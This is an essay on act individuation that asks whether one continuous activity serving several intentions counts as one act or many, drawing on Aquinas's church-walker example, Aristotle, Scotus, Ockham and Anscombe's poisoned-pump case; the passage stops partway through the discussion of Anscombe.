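# One act or many: counting a single agent's actions for moral judgement when one continuous activity serves several intentions

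## What does it mean to ask whether an activity is one act or many?

Act individuation is the part of the philosophy of action that concerns whether a person did one thing or several during a stretch of activity, and by what standard anyone could tell. People praise, blame and punish one another for particular acts, so judging someone's conduct presupposes some view, usually unspoken, of where one act stops and the next starts.

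A man walks to church without stopping. At first he goes in order to be admired, but on the way his purpose changes, and he continues in order to serve God. His movements stay the same throughout, and a passer-by would see one walk. How many acts did he perform?

The example comes from the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who raises it in *The Summa Theologica* (English edition 1947) as an objection that he then answers. The objection is that a continuous movement is one movement, and this one begins badly and ends well, so the same act can be both good and bad. Aquinas replies that the walk is one act in the order of nature but more than one morally, because the man's will changed on the way. William of Ockham, writing in the following century, found only one outward act of walking alongside two acts of will, according to *Ockhamist Modernity*, in the magazine First Things.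 The two men disagreed about what to count, not about how the walker moved or what he wanted.

### The terms

An *activity* is a stretch of behaviour, such as the walk to church, described in a way that leaves open how many acts it contains. An *act*, or action, is a particular thing an agent does at a particular time, which someone can judge on its own. Many active things do not perform acts in this sense. A fire burning a log is active, and ants building a nest do more than the fire, but the tradition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes sets apart what human beings do intentionally, such as making phone calls or knitting a sweater.

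Counting events will not settle the matter either. The walker took hundreds of steps, and each was an event, but nobody asks which steps were vain. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of action applied to ethics and law* (1998) distinguishes the question of what people do, which concerns moral and legal philosophers, from the question of which events occur.

It also matters whether the activity is over. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who is buttering toast may speed up, carry on in another room or never finish, but once the buttering is finished, its place, time and manner are settled. The walker's purpose may still change halfway to church, so a count made then is only provisional.

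*Intention* is what the agent aims at in acting, including the means the agent has chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention separates three common uses of the word: intending to do something in the future, acting with a further intention, and doing something intentionally. On Saturday night the walker intends to go to church the next day. On Sunday he walks there intentionally, with the further intention of being admired. He means to get to church throughout the walk, so "his intention changed" is true only of his further intention.

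An *end* is the result or good for the sake of which an agent acts, and one end can serve another. Earlier in the *Summa*, Aquinas compares intending to travelling from A to C through B. One part of the movement finishes at B, the whole finishes at C, and a person can intend either. For the walker, B is always reaching the church, while C is at first admiration and later God's service. Aquinas adds that someone who wants to take medicine for the sake of health wills both the medicine and the health in a single movement of will. The count therefore does not rise with each intermediate end. A worshipper who means to cross the square, climb the steps and open the door, all in order to pray, does not have a separate and competing purpose for each.

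Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a founding work of modern philosophy of action, treats *motive* as a wider term than *intention*. Some motives concern something that has already happened, as when a man takes revenge by killing the person who killed his brother. Others, such as friendship, help to interpret what a person does without naming a result the person is after. A motive can therefore change while the intention stays the same. A woman might carry soup to a sick neighbour at first out of friendship and then, remembering an old kindness, out of gratitude. Throughout, she intends the neighbour to eat. The walker, by contrast, comes to want a different result.

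The last distinction is between a kind of act and a particular act. Audi, in *The Scope of Intention*, uses the standard terms "act-type" for the first and "act-token" for the second. Giving alms is a type, and someone's handing a coin to a beggar this morning is a token of it. We can judge either. Aquinas says that giving alms is good as a kind of act, but that giving alms for the sake of vainglory is bad. The question "one act or many?" is about particular acts. The walker did things of two kinds, showing off and worshipping, but this doesn't settle whether he performed two particular acts, because one act can belong to many kinds, as one animal can be both a spaniel and a pet.

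### Intentions in turn and intentions together

An activity can have more than one intention behind it, either in succession, as with the walker, or simultaneously. A second man walking to the same church has simultaneous intentions if he wants both to be admired and to serve God from his first step until he reaches the door.

Arguments about successive intentions do not automatically apply to simultaneous ones. In the first man's walk, one purpose replaces another at some moment, however hard to locate, and dividing the walk there would give two shorter walks. The second man has both purposes throughout, so his walk has no such dividing point. Anyone who counts it as two acts must accept that two acts can occupy exactly the same stretch of road at the same time.

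Aquinas allows that a person can intend two things at once when one is for the sake of the other, as when someone mixes a medicine in order to heal. He thinks a person can also intend two things at once when neither is for the sake of the other. As evidence, he points out that people choose one thing over another because it serves more purposes, which they could hardly do if they could aim at only one purpose at a time.

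Modern philosophers have concentrated on acts that happen together. The University of Notre Dame's *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004) describes a debate centred on "coincident acts", which occur at the same time. Much of that literature therefore bears more directly on the second man than on the first. Real conduct can also combine the two patterns. The walker in the church story may have gone on enjoying the thought of admiring neighbours after his change of heart, in which case he had one purpose for the first half of the road and two for the rest.

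### Aristotle's conditions for one motion

The premise that a continuous movement is one movement comes from Aristotle, in *Physics*, where the subject is change in general and morality does not come up. Aristotle observes that people call motions "one" in several senses. Any change of place is one in genus with any other change of place. Any whitening is one in species with any other whitening. A motion is one without qualification only when it is numerically one, and for that it must meet three conditions together:

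- It must have one subject. Two men who recover at the same time, in the same way, from the same inflammation of the eye go through two recoveries of one kind.
- It must be one kind of change. A man may run and then at once fall ill of a fever. No time separates the running from the sickening, and still they do not make up one motion.
- It must occupy one unbroken time. If the moving thing comes to rest and then starts again, there have been two motions. When a man ceases walking, Aristotle says, the walking no longer exists.

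The conditions rest on Aristotle's definition of continuity, by which two things are continuous when the limits at which they touch become one and the same. In a torch-race, each runner sets off as the previous one arrives, so the runs are consecutive, but Aristotle denies that they form one continuous motion because they do not share a limit.

The walk to church passes the test for being one continuous movement. One man does all the walking, the only relevant change he undergoes is his change of place, and he never stands still. The two halves of the walk also share a limit, since the half he walks out of vanity ends at the point where the half he walks out of devotion begins.

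Aristotle counts a walk as one motion even if the road bends or the walker slows down. He calls such motion irregular and says it is one to a lesser degree, but he denies that fast and slow are different species of motion. The man's change of heart doesn't change the goal of his walk either. Aristotle names a motion after where it is going, and the goal of a change of place is a place, which here is the church throughout. The case would be less clear if the man had turned off towards the tavern.

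None of the three conditions concerns what the mover wants, so even a piece of gold can satisfy them. The number of motions can therefore be higher or lower than the number of purposes. The walker makes one motion with two successive purposes. Suppose a third man, whose only purpose is to serve God, stops on the way to tie his shoe. By Aristotle's rule he makes two motions, but it would be strange to credit him with two acts of piety. The premise about continuous movement therefore needs further argument before it can support a moral conclusion, though this does not refute Aristotle, who was not counting acts of piety.

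Aristotle notes that people also call a motion one when it is complete, and sometimes call an incomplete motion one as long as it is continuous. If we divide the walk at the man's change of heart, the first act would, oddly, be a walk to church that never reached the church, because by the time he arrived he was no longer walking there to be admired.

### What turns on the count

The church story first raises the question whether a single act can be both good and bad. Aquinas counters the objection with the principle that the same thing cannot have contrary qualities. Good and evil are contraries, so if the walk is one act, it cannot be both. But a thing can have contrary qualities at different times, as when water is cold and later hot. Someone who counts one act could therefore say that the walk was bad and became good. Many people will find it odd to say this of a deed rather than of the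 man who did it, and that gives them a reason to count two acts.

The count matters more because Aquinas also holds that an act must be good in every respect to be good, so a single defect makes it bad. If the walk is morally one act, the man's vanity in the first few hundred yards makes the whole walk bad, including the steps he took for God's sake. If it is two acts, his vanity makes only the first one bad.

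How we count acts can also affect how many wrongs we find. Suppose instead that the walker goes first to be admired and then to rob the poor box. He may have done one wrong thing with two bad purposes, or two wrong things. Aquinas discusses a different case that bears on this. A man wants to do something for a bad end but does not do it, and later wants it again and does it. Aquinas says that his act of will is doubled and a double evil results, although he does the deed only once. Aquinas then compares a man who gives up at an obstacle with one who keeps willing until the deed is done. The second man is worse because his willing lasts longer, which Aquinas treats as a difference in extent rather than number. Anyone who counts wrongs in this way has to decide whether a long-held purpose was one lasting act of will or a series of fresh ones.

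Writers on criminal law face the same problem. The legal theorist Michael Moore holds that every complex act is identical to a bodily movement, which would tie the number of a person's acts to the number of their movements. Goldman, in *Action and Crime*, finds Moore unconvincing on this point.

Finally, how we count acts affects how much of a person's conduct we can attribute to a given intention. Imagine someone who crosses town to return a friend's book and decides at the gate to steal the friend's watch. An accuser who says "he crossed town to rob his friend" treats the journey and the theft as one act and applies the late intention to all of it. A defender will reply that the crime began at the gate. Praise raises the same difficulty: the churchgoer intended to serve God when he arrived, but it does not follow that he intended to when he set out. Audi asks how much the content of a single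 intention can encompass. An answer would limit what the accuser and defender could each claim, but it would not settle whether an intention formed late can apply to steps already taken.

### Candidate criteria

Five standards for counting acts recur in philosophy and law. The first is physical continuity, on which an agent performs one act for as long as one movement of one kind goes on without a break. The second is the agent's will, on which a new act begins when the agent's willing changes, whatever the body is doing. The third approach is to take the true descriptions of what the agent did and ask whether there are as many actions as descriptions, as Anscombe does about a man who pumps poisoned water into a house. The fourth standard treats the steps that carry out one plan as one act, even with pauses between them. The fifth is normative and counts acts by the rules that the conduct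 breaks. Maher (2011), in *Action Individuation*, defends a broader relative of this idea, on which actions differ by what entitles someone to perform them and by what they entitle people to do next.

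## How can one continuous movement be several acts morally?

The objection about the church walker was that one act can be both good and bad. Aquinas accepts Aristotle's count, on which the walk is one movement, but denies that this settles how many moral acts it is. He compares the walk to a continuous surface that is part white and part black. The surface is one as something extended, since it has no gaps, but more than one as something coloured. Aquinas argues that the walk is likewise one movement but more than one moral act, because the will is the source of moral acts and the walker's will changed.

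It follows that an act that is one morally cannot be both morally good and evil, though an act that is one only by nature can be. The objector is therefore right that a single movement can be both good and bad, much as a single board can be both white and black. His only mistake is to treat the movement as a single moral act.

The coloured surface shows that something can be "one and also two" without contradiction, but it gives no reason to think that purposes divide a walk as colours divide a board. Half the road may have been in sun and half in shade, and nobody would count two acts for that reason. The argument therefore depends on the premise about the will. Support for that premise comes from *Man’s Ultimate End*, the question that opens this part of the *Summa*, where Aquinas reserves the name "human act" for what comes from a deliberate will. A man who strokes his beard while thinking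 hard about something else does something, but he does not perform a human act in this sense. Aquinas then treats human acts and moral acts as the same thing. If deliberate willing is what opens behaviour to moral judgement, it makes sense to look to the will for the point where one act stops and another starts.

Even if every moral act comes from the will, it doesn't follow that there is exactly one act for each willing. Similarly, bread comes from baking, but one baking can produce twelve loaves.

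### Which changes of will divide the walk

The walker might hear the bells and go more eagerly. Aquinas treats this as a change in intensity, which makes the will better or worse, and distinguishes it from an increase in the number of acts of will. A new intention that has no influence on the walking doesn't divide it either. *Treatise on Action*, a modern commentary on these questions of the *Summa*, describes a hunter who plans to kill his uncle some day for money. He shoots at what he takes to be a deer and kills the uncle. He intended murder when he fired, but the shot did not come from that intention. Similarly, if the walker resolves halfway along the road to serve God next week, he is still walking to be admired.

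The man has to start walking *for* the new end. According to the same commentary, when someone has already willed a means and later refers it to a new end, the original willing keeps whatever goodness or badness it had. The new end makes a difference only so far as the person wills the means again for its sake. So the walker wills his walking a second time when he has his change of heart, which begins a second moral act. His later devotion cannot make the first few hundred yards good, and by the same reasoning a crime that someone plans at the gate cannot make an innocent journey there bad. The commentary also considers someone who sets out for church to honour God, then remembers that a person he wants to sleep with will be there. It again counts two human acts, a good one followed by a bad one.

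### Object, end and circumstance

To see which changes of purpose matter morally, we need to know what gives an act its moral kind. In *The Goodness and Badness of Human Acts in General*, Aquinas considers an act's object, circumstances and end. The *object* is what the outward act is about, in the respect that matters to reason. A thief's object is taking what belongs to someone else, not just the purse, which is harmless in itself. The *circumstances*, such as when, where and how someone acts, belong to an act roughly as build and complexion belong to a man. The *end* is what Aquinas calls the proper object of the interior act of will.

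A circumstance can become part of an act's object. The place of a theft is normally a circumstance, but reason forbids harm to sacred places in particular, so if the thief steals from a church, the place becomes part of the object and the theft is also a sacrilege. The thief has still performed only one act. Aquinas says that a single moral act can belong to several moral kinds, even unrelated ones.

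Some objects have no moral character of their own. Aquinas's examples are picking up a leaf and taking a walk. Yet he denies that any particular deliberate act is morally neutral, since whoever performs it has an end that either accords with reason or does not. This makes the church walker an unusually easy case. Walking is indifferent in kind, so its moral character depends almost entirely on the end, and when the end changes, little else remains to make the walk one moral act. Someone might reply that the man's object is going to church, which is a good sort of thing to do. In that case the first half of his walk is still bad because of its end, as giving alms out of vainglory is.

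Acts of one natural kind can differ morally because natural kinds and moral kinds depend on different features. Aquinas's example in *Man’s Ultimate End* is killing a man, which is an act of virtue when the killer's end is justice and an act of vice when his end is to satisfy his anger. Elsewhere he compares sex within marriage with adultery. Both can produce a child, and they are the same as exercises of the power to generate, but sex within marriage accords with reason and adultery is contrary to it. These examples support the claim about kinds, but they do not show that one unbroken movement can contain two moral acts, because an execution and a killing in a rage would be two acts on any way of counting.

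A single act can also have two moral kinds. Aquinas says that a man who steals in order to commit adultery commits "two evils in one act". Theft does not of itself lead to adultery, so neither kind falls under the other. Aquinas compares such an act to a piece of fruit that is both white and sweet-smelling. When an act does of itself lead to the agent's end, as fighting well leads to victory, one kind falls under the other.

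The fruit and the painted surface make a useful pair. The fruit is white and fragrant all over, and it is one fruit. The surface is white in one place and black in another. The thief wills the theft for the sake of the adultery from the start, so both kinds run through everything he does. The walker's two purposes, by contrast, divide the road between them. (Someone who holds two unrelated ends from the first step fits neither picture neatly.)

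A remark by Aquinas in *Man's Ultimate End* poses a problem for this account. He says that numerically the same act has only one proximate end at any one time and takes its kind from that end, though it may also serve remoter ends. The walker's proximate end is arguably to reach the church throughout. If the proximate end alone fixes the kind, both halves of the walk are the same kind of act, and it is less clear why there should be two acts. Aquinas eases the difficulty in his later discussion, where the interior act takes its kind from the end the person seeks. Vanity and worship are then two kinds of willing, even if they direct the same steps. *The Goodness and Evil of Objects and Ends* reconciles the texts by drawing on another of his works, *De Malo*, and treating the outward act as both the object and the proximate end of the interior act. This reading also means that we cannot count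 the walker's acts by looking at the proximate end alone.

### Two acts by nature, one act morally

The converse case is more common, since it arises whenever someone decides to do something, such as walk, and does it. Aquinas discusses this case in *Whether command and the commanded act are one act, or distinct?*, where a command is a person's direction of his or her own powers. He considers three reasons for counting the command and the walking as two acts. They belong to different powers, one in the mind and the other in the legs. The command can occur without the walking, as when someone's legs fail. The command also comes before the walking.

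Aquinas accepts all three observations and still counts a command and its execution as one human act. Soul and body also differ and can separate, and the soul in a way comes before the body, yet a man is one thing. A command and its execution likewise form a whole with parts. Aquinas distinguishes this from the looser unity of a heap of stones or a people, which are really many things united only by their arrangement.

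Aquinas says the same about goodness. A bitter medicine is good only because it heals, so its only goodness is that of health. A pleasant-tasting medicine also heals, but its pleasantness is a second goodness. When an outward act is good only because of its end, it shares the goodness of the will. When its object is also good, as in almsgiving, one moral act has two goodnesses. So we can't count someone's acts by counting the good features of what they did.

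Recent scholars have stressed how closely an act of will is united with the act it commands. Löwe, in *Thomas Aquinas on the Metaphysics of the Human Act*, reads the human act as a composite of the two, with the act of will as form and the commanded act as matter. *The Goodness and Evil of Objects and Ends* likewise holds that the interior and exterior acts are related as form and matter, not merely as cause and effect.

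This distinction affects how we count the church walker's acts. If his will merely caused the walking, his second intention would be a new cause of something already under way. When a second locomotive takes over from the first, the passengers are still on one journey. But if the will gives the walking its form, a new will makes a new whole, even though his legs move as before. Aquinas says that a living body and a dead one differ in kind, though they may look alike at the moment of death. Language made for bodies and souls may not suit something that extends over time, like a walk. Duns Scotus and William of Ockham later gave their own accounts of how far a change of will affects the outward act.

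The walker performs at least three natural acts: willing to walk for admiration, willing to walk for God, and walking. Morally, the walker performs two acts, each consisting of one willing and the stretch of walking it directs. The walk by itself is one natural act and two moral ones, but the whole episode contains more natural acts than moral ones.

### One defect is enough

Aquinas's rule that an act must be good in every respect to be good, which he takes from the early Christian writer Dionysius, applies to these moral wholes. A man who steals to give to the poor acts badly because the object of his act is bad, even though its end is good. Giving alms has a good object, but a man who does it to be admired also acts badly because his end is bad.

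Under this rule, a touch of vanity doesn't make a generous gift worthless. Aquinas thinks that a bad act keeps whatever goodness it has, just as a blind man still has the good of being alive. Such an act is good in some respect and bad overall. Some bad acts are also worse than others. *Treatise on Action* explains that taking something valuable from a poor man is worse than taking a trifle from a rich one. So when Aquinas denies that one moral act can be both good and evil, he means that it can't be both overall, though it can have good and bad features. Theologians went on debating how these features combine. Gonet, in *De Concursu multiplicis moralitatis in eodem actu*, published in Paris in 1669, asked whether numerically one act can have two moral kinds at once, with badness coming from the agent's end and goodness from elsewhere.

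By Aquinas's argument, the walk would contain two moral acts even if both purposes were bad. Suppose the man walks first to be admired and then to cheat someone in the porch. Neither purpose is good, so the principle about contraries gives no reason to divide the walk. But the man's will has still changed, so there are still two acts. Aquinas therefore doesn't divide the walk only to avoid calling one act both good and evil.

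### The master and the servant

In the same article Aquinas answers an objection about a master and his servant. A servant is a sort of instrument of his master, so the servant's action is the master's, just as a tool's action is the workman's. But the master may give an order out of good will and the servant may carry it out with a bad will, and the same action would then be both good and bad.

Aquinas replies that the servant's act is the master's only so far as it comes from the master's command, so the servant's bad will does not make the master's act bad. Suppose a master sends money to a poor neighbour, and the servant hands it over with a sneer to humiliate the neighbour. The master has given alms, and the humiliation is the servant's act alone. This problem does not arise with a hand, because a hand has no will of its own and what it does at a person's command is simply part of that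 person's act. In the version in *Treatise on Action*, a teacher sets a paper for a student's benefit, and the teacher's act remains good even though the student fills the paper with bad grammar to annoy the teacher.

Aquinas handles a third objection in the same way. Aristotle held that doing something and undergoing it are one act, but Christ's suffering was good and the action of those who inflicted it was evil. Aquinas answers that the suffering and the action are two things morally, because each was voluntary through a different will.

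In both of these cases the two moral acts happen at the same time, so the image of colours lying side by side no longer fits. Each case also involves two people, each with a will, so Aquinas's answer about the servant does not justify splitting one person's will in two at a single moment.

### A lie in wartime Holland

A case of lying in wartime Holland raises a harder problem for Aquinas, because what determines an act's kind may not be what makes it one act.

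Suppose a Dutchman is hiding a Jewish family. Soldiers at the door ask whether anyone else is in the house, and he says no. His end is to save lives, but the object of his act is to assert something he believes to be false. Aquinas defines lying this way and holds that it is always wrong.

Aquinas finds two acts in the church story, where the end changes while the outward activity stays the same. The Dutchman instead pursues one end for months through different activities, building a false wall, sharing his rations and lying to soldiers. If the will makes an act one, his steady purpose should make all of this one act of rescue. But Aquinas also says that an act's object determines its kind, and by that standard the Dutchman's act at the door was a lie.

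Either way of counting seems to create a problem for Aquinas. If the lie is part of one long rescue, then under the one-defect rule the whole rescue is wrong, including the wall and the rations, because of one word at the door. He could avoid this by judging the lie only by its good end, but then a lie would stop being wrong whenever the liar had a good enough reason. If the lie is instead a separate act, the man's constant purpose did not make everything he did a single act, and it becomes doubtful whether the will determines the number of acts at all.

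The best Thomist reply begins with Aquinas's view that people will the means they choose as well as the ends they intend. He says that a person sins by willing a bad act, not only by willing a bad end. The Dutchman chose to say something false, and that choice and the words he spoke form one moral act, as a command and its execution do. The act is one because a single choice gives it its form. It belongs to two kinds because he chose a lie and chose it for the sake of a rescue. This does mean that one act can belong to two kinds, but Aquinas had already accepted that in the case of the man who steals in order to commit adultery.

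On this reply, building the wall and sharing the rations came from separate choices and were separate acts from the lie. Their shared purpose connects them to it only loosely. The defect in the lie does not make them defective, so Aquinas can condemn the lie while praising the man for sheltering the family.

The reply also rules out redescribing the lie as only a rescue. Porter (2015), in *Choice, Causality, and Relation*, argues that Aquinas does not connect choice and overall intention in a way that would let good aims change what a person chose to do. This reading fits Aquinas's account of lying, in which the intention to deceive completes a lie but is not needed for one. The Dutchman has therefore lied as soon as he speaks, whether or not he saves anyone. This is true even if the soldiers don't believe him, or if the family slipped out an hour earlier without his knowledge.

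Many readers will still think he did nothing wrong. They object to the absolute ban on lying, which they could reject while keeping Aquinas's way of counting acts, by holding that telling a falsehood to murderers is not a bad kind of act.

A more serious weakness is that the reply depends on knowing where one choice ends and the next begins. If a patient wills the medicine and the health in a single movement, as Aquinas holds, the Dutchman might also will the wall, the rations and the lie in a single movement, all for the sake of the rescue. A Thomist can answer that he chose afresh at the door, when he heard the question and could still have kept silent. This is plausible if the soldiers surprised him, but less so if he had settled on his answer the day the family arrived, practised it every night, and gave it without thinking. The wall and the lie would then come from one decision, and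 the Thomist would need some other reason to count the lie separately.

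## Does the outward act change when the intention behind it changes?

Aquinas finds two moral acts in the church walk because he treats an act of will and the walking it directs as one whole. Two later Franciscan theologians, John Duns Scotus (c. 1266–1308) and William of Ockham (c. 1285–1347), considered the act of will and the outward act separately and disagreed about the outward act. Scotus asks in the eighteenth of his *Quodlibetal Questions* whether an exterior act adds any goodness or badness to an interior act (English title from Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Selected Writings on Ethics*).

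An answer to that question about goodness need not say how many acts there are. Schierbaum (2021), in *The Double Intentionality of Moral Intentional Actions*, works out what Scotus's and Ockham's views imply about the number of acts, but cautions that neither explicitly discusses how to individuate acts. They do discuss whether an act already under way remains the same act when its circumstances change. The caution matters more for Scotus, because Ockham says outright that the walking remains the same act.

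Like Aquinas, both men assign the interior act to the will and the exterior act to another power that the will commands. Natural acts, such as digesting dinner or hearing a noise, do not come from the will, and nobody is responsible for them. No natural cause can stop a woman from willing to raise her arm, but weakness in the arm or a rope around it can keep it from rising. Scotus still holds people responsible for their exterior acts, because the will controls those acts indirectly.

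Scotus and Ockham also agree that the moral goodness of an interior act is intrinsic to it. By "intrinsic", Schierbaum means a property that a thing cannot lose and still be the same thing. A thing can lose an extrinsic property and stay the same, as a house does when its owner loses an election and it is no longer the mayor's house. Scotus and Ockham disagree about whether the goodness of an *exterior* act is intrinsic or extrinsic.

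### Scotus gives the deed a goodness of its own

For Scotus, an act is morally good when it is complete, meaning that it has every feature the agent's right reason (sound practical judgement) requires. These features include a suitable end, time, place and manner. Following Augustine, Scotus compares a good act to a good face, which has everything that suits a face, such as good proportions and a cheerful look. A suitable object, such as alms, is not enough without the other features. The agent must also actually make the judgement and act on it, not just be able to make it.

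Scotus then argues that right reason requires different things of an act of will and of an outward act. He concludes that each has its own kind of completeness, and that the outward act has a moral goodness distinct from that of the act of will behind it.

From this, Schierbaum works out the number of acts by asking where the deed's goodness comes from. An exterior act is good because a good interior act causes it. If that goodness is intrinsic to the deed, then whatever causes it also helps to make the deed the particular act it is, so a new interior act brings a new exterior act. On this reading, the church walker performs one exterior act out of vanity and a second out of devotion, even though he never stops walking. Osborne, in a book reviewed in First Things, also finds two exterior acts in Aquinas.

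The inference is open to doubt. In the passage Schierbaum quotes, Scotus says that the deed has a distinct goodness, but not that it would be a different deed without it. He also classes moral goodness as *accidental* goodness, and his own comparison suggests that a deed could lose its goodness and remain the same deed, just as a face that stops being cheerful is still the same face. Schierbaum notes that Scotus seems to deny that acts can extend over time, so he might reply that acts, unlike faces, don't last long enough to gain and lose features. But if no act extends over time, even a man who walks to church with a single purpose throughout performs many acts on the way, and a change of intention no longer explains why a walk contains more than one act.

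### Ockham's walker

Ockham includes far more in the act of will. In his view, the object an act of will is directed at is also one of its causes, and the end, the time, the place and the judgement of right reason are all *partial objects* of the act. Schierbaum explains this through Ockham's account of complex thoughts. Nobody can think that apples are delicious without thinking of apples. Similarly, when someone wills to give alms to the beggar in front of the supermarket, the beggar and the supermarket are parts of what they will. If any part changes, it is a different act of will.

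In one of Ockham's examples, as translated by Keele in *Ockham's Concerning Virtues and Vices*, the continent, or self-controlled, person feels an evil desire but wills what right reason dictates instead. Right reason is itself a partial object of that willing. Ockham also distinguishes between habits of will. A person may will to flee the evil desires he already has, or may also will to avoid the sights and conversations that would arouse them. Ockham counts these as two kinds of virtue because reason dictates something different in each case.

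He applies the theory to a man on his way to church. Schierbaum calls the man Peter and supplies some details. Peter sets out on foot to praise God. On the way he realises that it is Easter and decides to attend the Easter service. Later still, he wills to go because right reason tells him that he has a duty to. He performs three acts of will in turn:

1. He wills to go to church to praise God.
2. He wills to go to church to praise God during the Easter service.
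3. He wills to go to church to praise God during the Easter service, because it is his duty.

Peter's end is the same throughout, and he never wills anything bad. Still, each act of will has an object that the one before it lacked, so there are three acts of will. There is only one act of walking, which Ockham calls the "common object" of the three because Peter wills it in each of them.

The walking stays the same because it has a different sort of object. Ockham says that the object of eating is food and the object of walking is the road. The end, the time and right reason are only circumstances of the walking and have no causal influence on it. Eating a sandwich and eating ice cream are therefore different acts, but someone who starts a sandwich out of hunger and finishes it out of politeness has performed one act of eating. Taken strictly, this test has the odd result that turning into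 another street would do more to divide the walk than a religious conversion would.

Peter's walk is also awkward for Scotus. Schierbaum holds that circumstances can individuate interior acts for Scotus too. If each new interior act brings a new exterior act, Scotus has to say that Peter performed three exterior acts of going to church, one of which began when he remembered what day it was. That seems too many, especially since Peter, unlike Aquinas's walker, did not exchange a bad purpose for a good one.

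In *On Sin and Virtue*, Ockham considers the reverse of Aquinas's case, in which someone goes to church at first with a good intention and later with a bad one. He says that the act stays the same but is praiseworthy at first and blameworthy afterwards. Ockham can explain why this sounds odd. According to Freddoso in *William of Ockham (c. 1285 - 1347)*, he applies "morally good" directly only to certain acts of will. He applies it to exterior acts by "extrinsic denomination", because they conform to a good act of will. The walking stops being good because the will changes, not because the walking does, just as a house can stop being the mayor's without any change in the house.

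### The argument from control

Ockham makes the circumstances part of the act of will mainly because he thinks people should not become better or worse through something they do not control. Suppose a man wills to give money to his church purely for a tax break, and it then occurs to him that one ought to give for the love of God. Ockham holds that we do not control such judgements. If the man's existing act of will could become good when he made this judgement, he would have improved without doing anything. Someone unworthy of eternal life could become worthy of it in this way, which Ockham thinks would be disastrous. So the judgement can improve the man's will only if he wills the gift again in the light of it, which is a new act.

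Ockham denies that any exterior act is necessarily virtuous, because any such act can be done with a bad intention, it can come about naturally rather than freely, and God could bring it about alone. He then describes a man who deliberately throws himself off a precipice, repents on the way down, and for God's sake wills against his own fall. Ockham concludes that the descent is not necessarily vicious, because an act can be vicious only if it is voluntary and in the will's power, and the fall is no longer in the man's power.

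In the comments on *271. Do As You're Told*, an episode of Peter Adamson's History of Philosophy podcast, a listener objects that falling isn't an act. The listener argues that the real act was the jump, and that repenting later does not make it less sinful. Adamson is inclined to agree about the falling. Ockham does not excuse the jump, since the man willed it and that willing was bad. He claims only that the fall has no badness of its own that must last until the man hits the ground.

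The fall is still a poor analogy for the walk, because the walker can stop whenever he likes and his new intention keeps him walking, whereas the falling man's repentance does not keep him falling. Scotus could therefore agree that the repentance produces no new exterior act. He could also accept Ockham's principle about control but deny that the walk fails to meet it, since he already holds that indirect control is enough to make someone answerable.

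Ockham's stronger argument is that the same walk can be praiseworthy and then blameworthy, so its moral quality cannot be intrinsic to it. But this assumes that the walk remains one act when the intention changes, which Scotus denies on Schierbaum's reading. Neither man can use the example of the church walker to refute the other without first assuming his own view of how many acts the walk contains.

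Ockham has another argument that does not depend on the walk. If every good act owed its goodness to another act, the chain would never end, so some act must be good in itself. For Ockham, this act is loving God above everything and for God's own sake, which he says a created will cannot do viciously. The argument shows that goodness has to start somewhere, and Ockham has given reasons for thinking that it starts in the will. But it doesn't show that only acts of will are good. Scotus can agree that a deed gets its goodness from the will and still hold that the deed then has a goodness of its own, much as a room heated by a stove is really warm.

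Ockham also applies the principle about control to acts of will. In a case that Keele translates, a man refuses to fornicate and judges that he ought to accept prison sooner than give in. Ockham says that as long as the refusal and the judgement last, the man necessarily wills to accept prison and, unless something prevents him, necessarily goes there. Since willing to accept prison was not in his power, he deserves no credit for it or for going. The man therefore performs at least two acts of will and one outward act, but he deserves credit only for refusing to fornicate.

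### Is Ockham's walking still an action?

On Ockham's view, if Peter changes his mind on the road and decides to go to work instead, his walking is still numerically the same act, so his purpose plays no part in making it the act it is. Schierbaum concludes that Ockham's exterior act is merely a bodily movement and no longer an intentional action. Osborne, whom Schierbaum cites, similarly thinks that Ockham has given up the distinction between exterior acts and natural ones. Yet going to church seems to be more than moving one's legs. We ordinarily think that Peter *walks* with a purpose, not just that he has a purpose and it makes his legs move.

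A defender of Ockham might reply that "to church" can describe where a movement leads without mentioning anyone's purpose, as when a river runs to the sea. Ockham could then call the walking a walk to church, but a sleepwalker can also walk to church in this sense.

Schierbaum offers Ockham a better answer, that an intentional action is a composite of the act of will and the movement it causes. Going to church is then an action after all, and its purpose comes entirely from the act of will. Schierbaum finds Scotus closer to modern views influenced by Anscombe, which hold that moving one's body can itself be intentional, but does not think this is enough reason to dismiss Ockham.

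If we count composites, Ockham and Scotus also disagree less about number than they seem to. Peter performs three acts of will. If each forms its own composite with the walking it causes, he performs three intentional actions, which matches the number of exterior acts Scotus would count. Ockham could say instead that there is one composite whose act of will is replaced twice, but it is hard to see why he would, since he thinks that replacing even one partial object makes a new act of will. If he counts three, he and Scotus would agree on the number of intentional actions but still disagree about whether the walking itself was good.

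### What a judge should evaluate

Someone who follows Scotus should assess the willing and the deed separately, each against what right reason requires of it. If two women have an equally good will to give alms and a thief robs one of them on the way, the woman who hands over her coins has done something good that the other has not. On Schierbaum's reading, a follower of Scotus must also treat the walk as a new deed from the moment the walker's will changes.

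For Ockham the two women are morally equal. The judge should assess what each of them willed, and can call the almsgiving good only because of the will behind it. Outward acts still affect how we describe people. In the text that Keele translates, Ockham considers someone whose habit of will is strong enough to accept death by burning for the faith. He says the virtue can be complete without any outward act but, strictly speaking, is called heroic only when the act follows.

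A follower of Ockham would judge the church walker twice, once for willing to walk for admiration and once for willing to walk for God, and would not judge the walk separately. A follower of Scotus would make four judgements, because each willing has its own deed, which is also judged.

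## Are different descriptions of what someone did descriptions of one act?

Scotus and Ockham asked what happens to an outward act when the will behind it changes. Anscombe's question about counting acts comes up even when the will stays the same. A man is pumping drinking water into a house, knowing that someone has poisoned the source. He is moving his arm up and down, operating the pump, replenishing the water supply and poisoning the people inside. Is he performing four acts or one?

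Anscombe counts only one act. Because the man's fingers are round the pump handle, moving his arm is operating the pump. Because the pump feeds the house, operating it is replenishing the water supply, and because the water is poisoned, replenishing the supply is poisoning the household. Each description takes in more of the man's surroundings, but he doesn't have to do anything more to make it true.

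The descriptions also have an order, which we can find by asking the man why he does each thing. He moves his arm to operate the pump, operates the pump to replenish the supply, and replenishes the supply to poison the household. Pfeifer (1989), in *Actions and Other Events*, explains that Anscombe asked how many acts there are because she wanted to know how the man's intentions fit together. If there is one act under four descriptions, we can equally well say that he has four intentions or that he has one, to poison the household.

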